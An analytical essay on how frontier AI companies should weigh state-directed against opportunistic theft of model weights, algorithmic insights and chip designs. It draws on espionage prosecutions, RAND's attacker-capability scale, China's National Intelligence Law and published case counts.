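# State-directed and opportunistic theft: what each means for security planning at frontier AI companies

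## Two accounts of who steals AI technology, and what there is to steal

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their secrets, chiefly the files that make up a finished model and the methods behind it, cost a great deal to produce and far less to copy. Anyone protecting those secrets has to decide which kind of thief to plan for, because a control that stops a departing engineer may do little against a foreign spy agency. Controls that might stop a spy agency, such as sealed facilities and limits on researchers' travel, slow down the company's own work.

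There are two competing accounts of who is likely to steal AI technology. In state-directed theft, a government body, usually an intelligence service, orders, funds or runs the operation. In opportunistic theft, an employee or firm starts the theft for its own gain, without government orders. The two differ in who starts the theft, who pays for it, what the thief wants, and what happens when the victim blocks it.

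### Who sends the thief

State-directed theft starts with tasking, an instruction from an intelligence service to obtain a particular thing. The clearest American example is the case of Yanjun Xu, whom the Department of Justice describes as the first Chinese intelligence officer to stand trial in the United States after extradition. A jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

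Opportunistic theft starts with someone who already has the material, or with a firm that wants a product. A California man named Li kept his employer's proprietary files after losing his job in January 2018. He set up a consultancy the next month, and from 2020 he worked for a chain-and-bearing manufacturer based in China. His work for a Chinese company does not by itself make the theft state-directed, and according to the Department of Justice, the benefit he admitted to was his own.

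A government pays for an operation whether or not it yields anything, and may want things that have no market price, such as knowledge of what a rival's military will soon be able to do. An employee or a firm needs a return, so they have to steal something they can sell, build on or trade for a better job.

The two accounts matter most to a security team when it blocks an attempted theft, though they differ less sharply here than they first seem to. In June 2017 Coca-Cola told Xiaorong You, a chemist who tested the coatings inside drink cans, that it would lay her off in sixty days. She tried to copy confidential formulas to a personal hard drive, but the company's network controls stopped her. On her last night she moved the files to her Google Drive account and from there to a USB stick, according to *United States v. You* (2023), the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals ruling on her conviction.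 Even a lone employee, then, may try a second route after being blocked, but You could use only the access her own account gave her, and only until her job ended.

An intelligence service can try a different person as well as a different method. In a study of how to protect AI models, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists bribery, extortion and placing job candidates alongside hacking and physical break-ins. It also points out that states reuse their tools, so another attempt costs much less than building the capability did.

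### Theft that a state rewards without ordering it

While she worked at Coca-Cola, though, You applied for Chinese government grants to start a coatings company in China, and she got them. This makes her more than a simple opportunist. Cases like hers need a middle category of state-encouraged theft, which no one orders but the state rewards through public money, talent programmes or industrial targets.

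The trial of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer who developed seals for steam turbines, shows how China rewards people who bring it technology. Every five years the Chinese government publishes a plan naming its economic priorities, and provinces and cities write policies to match. The plan in force from 2016 to 2018 favoured aero engines and industrial gas turbines. One city's science bureau offered approved high-tech firms a 15 per cent tax rate, cash rewards of up to a million and easier access to loans. The Thousand Talents Program, begun in 2008 and overseen by the Chinese Communist Party, offered salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who brought knowledge from American research to China. Zheng had won a place in the program in 2012.

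He and his relatives then founded turbine-seal companies in China. One company drafted an application to a provincial committee for about 620 million yuan and some 21 acres of land, promising that its products would fill a gap in China's technology. Meanwhile, Zheng was sending himself General Electric's design files. He encrypted 40 of them, hid them inside a picture of a sunrise and emailed the picture to his own account under the subject line "nice view". He had downloaded the encryption program from the internet, so his use of it doesn't suggest a spy's training. These facts come from the Second Circuit's August 2024 appeals ruling in *United States v. Zheng*, whose account of the evidence includes no official asking for a General Electric drawing. Officials had advertised for a kind of company, and Zheng could build one faster with his employer's files.

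Barry Naughton, an economist who testified for the prosecution at You's trial, said that the Chinese government would rather acquire technology legally, but that an applicant could still win an award with technology they did not own. According to the Sixth Circuit, You and her Chinese business partner received about $150,000 and were promised a four-year salary subsidy, a laboratory, research funds, housing and a car. The Department of Justice refers to millions of dollars in grants to the pair. Either sum would have been tempting to You, who was facing redundancy as a chemist.

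The incentive can work even when no money is paid. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who worked for American defense firms, asked a development zone in Hangzhou for 40 million yuan to reproduce one firm's chip designs. The court papers show that he applied but do not show an award, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a trade publication. He also wrote, in an email that the Department of Justice translated, that he wanted to "do something" for China's military circuits, so money was not his only motive.

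Some analysts would include these cases in the first account. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank's history of Chinese economic espionage, places Zheng and You within a state campaign, and its key points include the claim that Beijing coordinates cyber, human and corporate channels. That may be a fair description of policy, but it is a poor guide to what a company will face on a given day, because a talent programme gives more employees a reason to steal without making them more skilled. The state gives these employees somewhere to take the files afterwards, but they still steal with an employee's access and tools.

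### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is its layout before training. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An engineer can remember the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The main obstacle to theft is the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, because a company can watch for a transfer that large.

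Algorithmic insights are techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They include model designs, ways of cleaning data, methods of improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 study, is the standard treatment of how to protect them. The report cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can substitute for a large amount of hardware. A thief can also use a stolen method in several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one.

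Insights of any size can be stolen, whether they fill tens of thousands of lines of code or fit into a conversation at a party. But a training recipe is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out. To profit from one, a lone employee has to find an employer, an investor or a government with a data centre. An insight also loses value over time, because rivals may discover it independently within weeks.

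Chip and data-centre designs are the third target. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took information about the processors on which Google runs its AI, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. Stolen designs are harder to use than stolen weights, because someone still has to manufacture the chips or build the data centre. That takes capital, and government subsidies are one source of it. Fei Ye and Ming Zhong, whom agents arrested at San Francisco airport in 2001 with stolen trade secrets from Sun Microsystems and Transmeta in their luggage, had set up a company to make a microprocessor. They expected funding from the city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang and had promised both a share of the profits, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Men Plead Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from Silicon Valley Companies* (2006).

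The last target is a model's capabilities, which a rival can partly copy through distillation, or training its own model on the other model's answers. RAND counts distillation among the 38 methods of attack in its study. The rival needs enough access to collect many answers, a model of its own, and the means to train it. It doesn't need to break into the company's network or recruit an insider, so distillation fits neither account of the thief well.

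### A scale of attackers

RAND's two reports classify attackers by what they can bring to an operation, regardless of who sent them. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each covering operations up to roughly the size given for that level.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
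| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 (insider) | An insider, with far less money and skill | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive material |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
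| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND's names for the levels can mislead. OC2, "professional opportunistic efforts", covers hackers who go after whatever target is easy. It does not cover employees who steal for gain, whom RAND places in OC3 with criminal syndicates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group the two because a robust defense against an insider takes about as much investment as one against a syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap.

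Most of what people picture as state-directed theft falls under OC4 and OC5. OC4 operations are routine for the leading cyber powers, which can each run more than 100 a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The two ways of sorting thieves give different results for people like Zheng. A subsidy from Beijing does not raise an engineer above OC3, but bribery or blackmail by an intelligence service can, because the service can add its own hackers, money and patience to the access he already has. The two kinds of engineer may look the same to their employer.

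### The two American crimes

Court records supply much of the public evidence about who steals technology, and American law classifies thefts in yet another way. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Section 1831 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*, makes it a crime to steal, copy or receive a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will help a foreign government, one of its agents, or a body tied to it (a "foreign instrumentality"). An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers anyone who intends to turn a secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and who intends or knows that this will injure the owner. The maximum prison term is 10 years. Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies.

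Section 1831 concerns the thief's state of mind and does not require that a government requested the theft. Zheng argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove intelligence activity sponsored or coordinated by a foreign government, and that he had meant at most to enrich himself. The Second Circuit rejected the first argument because, under the statute's plain text, the foreign government is only the party that benefits. On the second, the trial judge had already held that a thief can intend to benefit both himself and a government. The jury had convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and failed to agree on seven others.

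The list of possible beneficiaries is also wide. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) defines a "foreign instrumentality" to include any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The Sixth Circuit held that You's joint venture qualified, citing its government funding and the city officials who travelled with her to court an Italian supplier. Xu Jiaqiang, who took source code from his former employer, pleaded guilty to economic espionage for the benefit of China's National Health and Family Planning Commission, a civilian health agency.

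The Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived page of the prosecutors' manual, gives a narrower reading. It advises that where the beneficiary is a business, prosecutors need evidence of government sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity", and should otherwise charge under section 1832. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* is a model jury instruction for federal courts in California, where several of the leading AI companies are located, and in other western states. A comment on the instruction ties its use to the same sort of evidence. But the elements a jury must find under the instruction are the same as in Zheng's case and do not mention tasking, and "sponsored" can describe a grant as well as a spy's orders.

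A conviction for economic espionage therefore does not show that an intelligence service was involved, though commentary often overlooks this. FDD describes Ding's thefts as committed on behalf of the Chinese government, which a verdict under section 1831 does not have to establish. The Department of Justice (2020) reported that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure is based on who would allegedly benefit, so it would cover both the intelligence officer Xu and the chemist You.

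The charge can also understate a state's role. Gong had told Chinese officials that his converters would determine the accuracy and range of radar systems, but he pleaded guilty to a single count of trade secret theft, Courthouse News reported. Counting only section 1831 convictions would therefore miss state-encouraged thieves like him.

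## The case for planning against intelligence services

People who think AI companies should plan mainly against spies argue from the damage one theft could do, what intelligence services can do, what a state can demand of its citizens, and how little espionage becomes public, rather than from criminal convictions. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, describes Chinese theft of American technology as "a well-resourced national strategy directed from the highest levels" of the Communist Party. The writers are building a secure communications product, so they stand to gain if companies agree with them, but people with different interests make much the same argument.

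### One theft and a national lead

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He thinks the United States gains very little by pulling ahead of China. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he argues that China can take the American advances at any moment and catch up.

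The theft need not be large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that foreign agencies mostly want algorithmic knowledge, which can amount to a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. RAND points out that a government that stole the weights could abuse the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. This would harm the public as well as the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it.

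Stolen weights cover only one generation of model, so "erase a lead" overstates what a single theft can do. An intelligence service that wanted to stay level would have to regain access each time the victim trained a new model, or keep its access throughout. Intelligence services are better suited to this than departing employees, which strengthens the case for planning against them, but it also means the danger is more a long-running presence inside the company than a single theft.

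### Capacity and interest

RAND estimates that each leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The known scale of American operations makes this plausible. According to a *Washington Post* report that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of digital and physical implants. The figures for China are less certain, as RAND says only that a former FBI director "implied" a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers.

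More important for a security plan, some methods are open only to the strongest attackers. RAND judged eight of its 38 methods of attack likely infeasible for anyone at OC3 or below but likely feasible at OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and its own staff may not be protected against those eight. The number is rough, however, because RAND's experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can.

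An intelligence service can also use stolen personal data to choose which employees to approach. The Cipher Brief article attributes three breaches to state-linked actors: those of the US government's security-clearance files, the health insurer Anthem and the credit agency Equifax. Together they exposed who holds a clearance, who has been ill and who is in debt. An officer with all three sets of records could identify the employee most likely to accept money, whereas a rival firm would have to guess.

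None of this shows whether a particular company is a target. A hundred operations a year have to cover every foreign ministry, army and weapons maker that a government cares about. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that China-related hacking activity rose 150 per cent in 2024, but that figure covers every industry. There is more specific evidence of interest in AI models. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, published an article about AI risks. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China,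 but his concern gives him an obvious reason to want to know more about them. This falls well short of evidence that his ministry has assigned anyone to collect intelligence on them.

### Two operations with a government behind them

Yanjun Xu, the Chinese officer whom an American jury convicted in 2021, worked for the Ministry of State Security's branch in Jiangsu province. According to the Department of Justice, he spent years identifying experts at aviation companies and bringing them to China, often on the pretext of a university talk. In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received such an invitation. GE made a composite jet-engine fan that no competitor had managed to duplicate. The engineer flew to China about two months later, gave his talk and met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association. His hosts covered his travel and paid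 him $3,500.

In January 2018 Xu asked the engineer for information on GE's "system specification, design process". By then the FBI had found out about the trip and the engineer was cooperating, so the engineer sent Xu a two-page document with GE's approval. Xu then asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer and proposed meeting in Europe during a business trip. Belgian authorities arrested him when he arrived for the meeting on 1 April 2018.

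Ten months passed between the invitation and the first improper request. During that time, the engineer's contact with Xu would have looked to his employer like an ordinary academic visit, and a monitoring system had little to detect. FBI counterintelligence work, not an alarm on GE's network, exposed the operation.

The Saudi operation at Twitter moved faster. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. Prosecutors said he met a Saudi official in London in late 2014 and received a luxury watch. He soon began looking up private details of accounts that criticised the kingdom, including the email address and telephone number behind one of them. The official wanted to know who the critics were, information that had little commercial value but mattered a great deal to the Saudi government.

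Abouammo received his first payment in 2015, when $100,000 was paid into a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. He received hundreds of thousands of dollars in all, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Indian newspaper Mint. He left Twitter in 2015. FBI agents questioned him at his home in Seattle in October 2018, and he gave them a false invoice to explain one of the payments. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, who had flown to Saudi Arabia the day after the company confronted him about his use of its data.

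Twitter's experience complicates the case for planning against intelligence services. It confirms that a government will pay a technology company's employee for a specific item, and that more than three years can pass before investigators reach him. But Abouammo used access he already had, so the Saudi government had to supply only money and a reason to look, not hacking tools. A rule that let staff open private account data only when their work required it would have obstructed him regardless of who was paying him.

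AI companies now train their staff to expect such approaches. Mint describes an OpenAI scenario in which a spy with a child makes small talk about work with an employee who has also brought a child to the playground. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards clean in case someone has recruited the cleaners.

### What China can require of its citizens

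Many people who favour planning against intelligence services argue that China can order its citizens to help, rather than courting them as Xu had to court his engineer. They rely on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which the legislature adopted on 27 June 2017 and which took effect the next day.

Articles 7 and 14 of China's National Intelligence Law matter most. Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation used in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand the help they need. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs their lawful work can face dismissal, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The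 law also provides rewards for people who make a significant contribution (Article 9) and compensation for those who lose property by helping (Article 25).

It is disputed whether the law applies to Chinese nationals living abroad. A Canadian member of parliament gave the broadest reading in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, saying that the law compels all Chinese nationals, "at home and abroad", to collaborate on request. He based this on Article 7 read together with Article 10, which allows the agencies to work both inside China and overseas. But Article 10 covers where the agencies operate, and neither article mentions citizens who live in another country. That a Chinese engineer in San Francisco would have to collaborate is therefore an inference from the two articles.

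The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has been more careful. Its June 2023 bulletin for companies, *Safeguarding Our Future*, warns that the law "may force" Chinese nationals employed by American firms in China to assist, but tells readers not to rely on it for legal analysis. On that reading, the law is a serious problem for AI companies with offices in China and a less certain one for those without.

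Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, thinks the danger lies in the law's vagueness. Earlier security laws mostly required citizens to guard against foreign spies, while this one requires them to help their own country's intelligence agencies. It does not define "intelligence work", distinguish obstructing an agency from failing to help it, or give an explicit right to refuse. The drafters removed "enterprises" and social "groups" from the list of those who must assist but kept "organisations", and Tanner doubted that foreign businesses would gain much from the change.

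The law can also be read more mildly. It requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights (Article 8) and gives anyone the right to report abuses (Article 27), though Tanner notes that complaints may have to go to the agencies themselves. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage*, a briefing from August 2017, describes the law as partly catching up with structures that other countries built decades earlier. It still predicted that foreign fears would grow because Chinese firms would have to give intelligence officers cover.

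The legal argument probably matters less to a security team than the attention it gets would suggest. A service that wants to press an engineer abroad can threaten relatives at home, and it could do that before 2017. The law also doesn't help a security team work out which employees are at risk. Antena 3 cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States. Article 7 applies equally to every Chinese citizen among them, whether or not a service has approached them. Abouammo was an American citizen who had no legal duty to Saudi Arabia, which weakens the case for vetting staff by nationality.

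### Thefts that never become public

The remaining argument is that public records undercount state-directed thefts. Intelligence services try not to get caught, and when they succeed, there is no court case. A company that plans from those records will therefore focus on opportunistic thieves and underprepare for intelligence services.

RAND offers the best support for this. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. This is stronger evidence than a guess about hidden attacks, because the experts knew of some of them. RAND also observes that most hacking groups able to maintain access to a network, which are usually state-backed, go undiscovered for years. It concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate" advanced attacks.

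However, outsiders cannot check this testimony, and it covers every kind of target, from power stations to foreign ministries. RAND also relied on it for its own list, which includes a few advanced methods because several experts said states had used them, although there was no public evidence. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker could do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often anyone has used these methods against an AI company.

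Coxon went much further in an interview on Patrick Bet-David's podcast, reported in October 2026, saying that China already has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. When Bet-David pressed him, he put his confidence at 90 per cent. *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (Infobae, 2026) gives the fullest account of his grounds. Coxon said that people inside the companies talk about it, sometimes as a joke, and that it is a serious matter. He named no suspects, said he did not want a witch hunt, and acknowledged that he was not an expert in security procedures. He complained that the companies do not run background checks on staff who are building what he thinks could be a superweapon.

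Paul Triolo, who studies China's technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, an article on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News, noted that Coxon had produced no evidence. Triolo has the stronger argument, because office talk can spread just as easily when there is no spy, and Coxon's work on pre-training gave him no special insight into counterintelligence. Coxon may well be right that spies are there, and Amodei has also said he assumes that some spying on AI companies has succeeded. But Coxon's 90 per cent is better read as a measure of how worried he is, and the claim harms Chinese colleagues, who have no way to disprove it.

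Some professional threat assessors reason the same way. After prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio in a company conference room, a security consultant told the *Journal* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". The charge did not allege that the employee was working for any government.

How well undercounting can explain an empty public record depends on how many state thefts have occurred and how often such thefts become public. Suppose that one successful state theft in twenty becomes public, independently of the others. If intelligence services had carried out ten thefts at AI companies, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none had become public, so an empty record would offer little reassurance. After a hundred thefts the chance would be 0.6 per cent, and an empty record would be strong evidence against a campaign on that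 scale. If only one theft in a hundred becomes public, the chance after a hundred thefts rises to 37 per cent.

Nobody knows what share of intelligence operations is detected, so someone who believes in the threat can explain every quiet year by assuming that the spies are better hidden than previously thought. After enough such adjustments, no record could count against the belief. To avoid that, anyone making the argument has to commit to a rough detection rate and a date by which cases should have surfaced. Hidden operations do tend to surface eventually, through a defector, a leak or a belated discovery on an old server. Frontier AI companies have been worth a major operation for only a few years, so delay can still easily explain a thin record. If the record is still thin in 2035, delay will be a less convincing explanation.

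Thefts by employees and rivals are undercounted too. A company has reasons to keep quiet about an engineer who left with its files, such as embarrassment and the cost of a lawsuit. Unreported cases therefore strengthen the argument for planning against spies only if state-directed thefts go unreported more often than these others. That seems likely for the most advanced hacking, but it is much less clear for a paid insider like Abouammo.

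## The case for planning against ambitious employees and rival firms

Unlike Yanjun Xu, most people whom American prosecutors charge with stealing trade secrets already had access to them through their work. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012) covers the roughly 124 cases that prosecutors had brought since the law took effect in 1996. In more than 90 per cent of them, the defendant worked for the victim or for one of its vendors or contractors. In cases where the purpose was clear, about 70 per cent of the defendants wanted to start a company or to use the material in a new job without telling the new employer. Nearly all the rest gave the secret to a competitor or tried to sell it to one.

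On these figures, stolen files end up at rival firms more often than those firms ask for them. An Intel engineer named Pani took details of the company's newest microprocessors just before he left for its rival AMD, where he hoped they would help his career. Source code was the most common kind of stolen secret, with 17 cases.

Defenses against outside hackers would have stopped few of these people. Motorola had guards, cameras, firewalls, limits on who could open which files, staff training and audits. Hanjuan Jin, an engineer there, returned from more than a year of medical leave and downloaded thousands of documents on her first day back, few of them related to her work. She also walked out several times with papers in her arms. Motorola might never have found out if she had not given evasive answers about how much cash she was carrying, which led officers at a Chicago airport to stop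 her on her way to Beijing.

American rivals offer thieves the same rewards as foreign rivals do. The lawyer Andrew Kim found in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) that 42 per cent of defendants had allegedly stolen for an American person or business, against 46 per cent for one in China. A company that looked only for links to China would miss more than half of these defendants.

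### What the collections of cases count

Three collections of cases give some evidence of how common such thieves are. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA officer, has built the largest. His first count, in The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018), covered 274 cases of Chinese espionage worldwide since 2000. He included illegal exports as well as stolen secrets and sorted the cases by "customer", meaning the organisation that received the material. For example, when someone tried to ship an anti-tank missile to China, he assumed that the army was the customer. This method can identify who wanted an item but not who started the theft.

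By 2020, Eftimiades's collection had grown to 595 cases, and *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (Eftimiades, 2020) described all of them as sanctioned and abetted by the Communist Party. That seems hard to reconcile with his 2018 finding that companies or individuals had acted purely for commercial benefit in about 60 cases. 19FortyFive's *How China Spies*, a review of his book, gives a percentage breakdown of the 595 cases. Cooper (2025) reports in *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil*, an account of a briefing by Eftimiades, that the collection later reached 855 cases.

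The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States. The incidents date from 2000 to 2023, according to EESC, a Lithuanian research centre. The list includes hacking and covert influence but excludes smuggling and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property.

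Kim used court filings and Department of Justice press releases to study 190 Economic Espionage Act prosecutions of 276 defendants. Only his collection, of the three, includes thefts committed for American firms, but he did not separate state beneficiaries from private ones.

| Collection | Cases and years | Intelligence services | Military | State-owned firms | Private firms and individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
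| Eftimiades, in The Diplomat | 274, from 2000 to 2018 | No total given | 22% | 26% | About 22% |
| Eftimiades, in 19FortyFive | 595, over ten years according to the reviewer | 16% | 19% | 20% | 23% (firms only) |
| Eftimiades, in Cooper | 855, years not given | 50% | Almost 30% | Within the remaining fifth | Within the remaining fifth |
| CSIS | 224, from 2000 to 2023 | 49%, all government and military employees | Included at left | No separate share | 41% (private Chinese citizens) |
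| Kim | 190, from 1996 to 2020 | No share given | No share given | No share given | No share given |

The CSIS shares cover only incidents where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent. The remaining 10 per cent involved non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

Eftimiades's figures are hard to reconcile. The Ministry of State Security (the intelligence service in his counts) and the army together account for 35 per cent of the 595 cases but nearly 80 per cent of the 855. If the larger collection contains the smaller one, their share could have reached only about 55 per cent, even if they were responsible for all 260 added cases. Either he reclassified many older cases, or the later percentages don't cover the whole collection. Until he explains the change, the 2025 figures are weak evidence that intelligence services dominate. For the 595 cases, Eftimiades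 also puts employees of state-owned firms at about 23 per cent, slightly above the reviewer's figure of 20 per cent for such firms.

CSIS sorts incidents by who carried them out, so its "private Chinese citizens" could include both an engineer looking for a better job and one working for an intelligence officer. It says it focuses on intelligence officers and their agents, yet its list includes an apparently ordinary job-changer, David Yen Lee, who took files from the paint maker Valspar after accepting a vice-presidency at Nippon Paint in Shanghai. The lawsuits it left out probably matter more, because they outnumber the listed incidents by more than five to one. Including them would have cut the 49 per cent sharply, unless government employees were behind many of those disputes too.

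Other researchers classify espionage differently. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, defines state espionage as obtaining information from the US government in a foreign government's interest, and commercial espionage as taking proprietary information from American firms or people. These categories depend partly on the victim, so an intelligence officer who steals from an engine maker doesn't fit neatly into either.

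Prosecutors' choices also affect the counts. Only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants, or 11 per cent, were charged with economic espionage. Bloomberg Law gives several reasons these charges understate foreign governments' involvement. A government's link to a theft is hard to prove, and the extra charge adds little to the likely sentence. Agents who uncover a link may also have to hand the case to counterintelligence colleagues, which gives them a reason not to pursue the link.

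Prosecutors also decide which cases the public hears about. Kim found that the Department of Justice issued press releases about 83 per cent of defendants with Chinese names but only 51 per cent of those with Western names. A set of cases collected from public announcements will therefore overstate the share linked to China. In Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), an earlier study of 136 cases up to July 2015, 34 per cent involved a beneficiary in China and 48 per cent an American one. The samples differ, so the later rise to 46 per cent for China may reflect more theft, more investigation or a fuller set of cases. James Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, disputes the earlier study's methods and argues that nationality matters more than ethnicity, but this dispute over who steals doesn't settle how many thieves acted on a state's orders.

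Finally, the collections include only thefts that were discovered. The 2012 study lists DuPont, Dow, Corning, Lockheed and Boeing as victims more than once, and suggests that this is partly because they are good at finding thefts and willing to report them. As argued earlier, skilled spies leave fewer cases to count. The collections therefore support the claim that most prosecuted insiders acted for their own gain, but they cannot show that most thefts are of that kind.

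How theft happens is less disputed than who is behind it. ITIF, which blames Chinese talent programmes for much insider theft, still calls insiders the most damaging channel. A company can agree with ITIF about Beijing's role and still plan mainly around the risk from its own staff.

### From the outside offer to the airport

A self-motivated theft usually starts with an outside offer or a plan to start a company. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) describes an indictment alleging that Linwei Ding began copying Google's files shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer. Employers rarely see such offers or plans, though travel may hint at them. Jin had spent a great deal of time in China during her leave, and the court record contains no sign that Motorola checked. But engineers at AI companies often get outside offers and most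 steal nothing, so an offer is a poor reason to suspect anyone.

Copying files is the first step in a theft that reliably leaves a trace. Xiang Dong Yu accepted a job in China while working for Ford and copied 4,000 documents to an external hard drive before telling Ford about the job. Logs can show an unusual volume of downloads, the use of a removable drive, or access to files unrelated to someone's work. They are less useful against a patient employee who copies files she uses every day, and they can't detect an engineer memorizing a training method.

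Some thieves then try to hide what they have taken. Hong Meng, a DuPont chemist who had accepted a post at a Beijing university, sent 109 chemical samples there through an intermediary. Encrypting files or transferring them to a personal account can attract attention, but many thieves do neither. In The Diplomat, Eftimiades reported 23 cases in which private companies or individuals made no real effort at secrecy and 21 in which they made very little. He also found no discernible tradecraft in nine Ministry of State Security cases, so a government may be behind even a clumsy theft.

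Resignation is the first step an employee has to announce. A Bloomberg Law article recommends immediately cutting off access to proprietary files, holding an exit interview, and asking the employee to attest that they are taking nothing confidential. For anyone who handled valuable secrets, the company should also consider checking several months of computer and travel records. Chunlai Yang, a programmer at the exchange operator CME Group, allegedly began downloading source code about six months before he gave notice, so a check of only his last two weeks would have missed most of the downloads.

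After the employee leaves, mainly border officers and investigators can still act. The FBI arrested Yu when he returned to the United States in October 2009. Agents found 41 Ford design specifications on a laptop belonging to his new employer, Beijing Automotive, and he had opened each of them while working there. This evidence helped the prosecution, but Ford's competitor had already benefited from the specifications.

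The sequence can start differently, as it did for the Coca-Cola chemist Xiaorong You, who began copying after learning that she would lose her job. It still gives security teams a short list of moments to watch, though many young AI companies may not be watching any of them. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller firms he had advised hadn't thought about insider theft at all. He suggested starting with an inventory of the company's proprietary data and who can access it.

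### Whether prison and lawsuits deter

An engineer with a career and a home in California has much more to lose from prosecution than an intelligence officer who stays in China. Most defendants also remain within reach of the courts after being charged. Of the 249 whom Kim identified as released on bail, only one fled.

Yet the threat of punishment is weaker than the statute suggests. Of the 81 people sentenced by 2012, 38 per cent served no prison time. In Kim's study, half of the convicted defendants with Western names received only probation. Their sentences averaged 12 months, against 27 for defendants of Chinese descent, though Kim could not control for the seriousness of the crimes. An employee who takes files to a domestic rival may reasonably expect a light sentence, if prosecuted at all.

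The bigger weakness of legal deterrence is that prosecutions are rare. Bloomberg Law cites research that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Even in the first three years of the Trump administration, when the rate was highest, prosecutors charged only about 16 people a year under the Act nationwide. Companies are reluctant to report thefts, and prosecutors' guidelines often disfavour cases in which the victim could sue instead.

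Kim concludes that the law is not deterring theft, but the data cannot prove it. A study of prosecutions includes only people whom the law failed to deter, and nobody knows how many others considered copying files and decided against it. Deterrence probably works best on employees who intend to stay in the country. It works much less well on someone who plans to leave for China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Kim set aside 17 defendants who were charged while abroad and had never faced a court.

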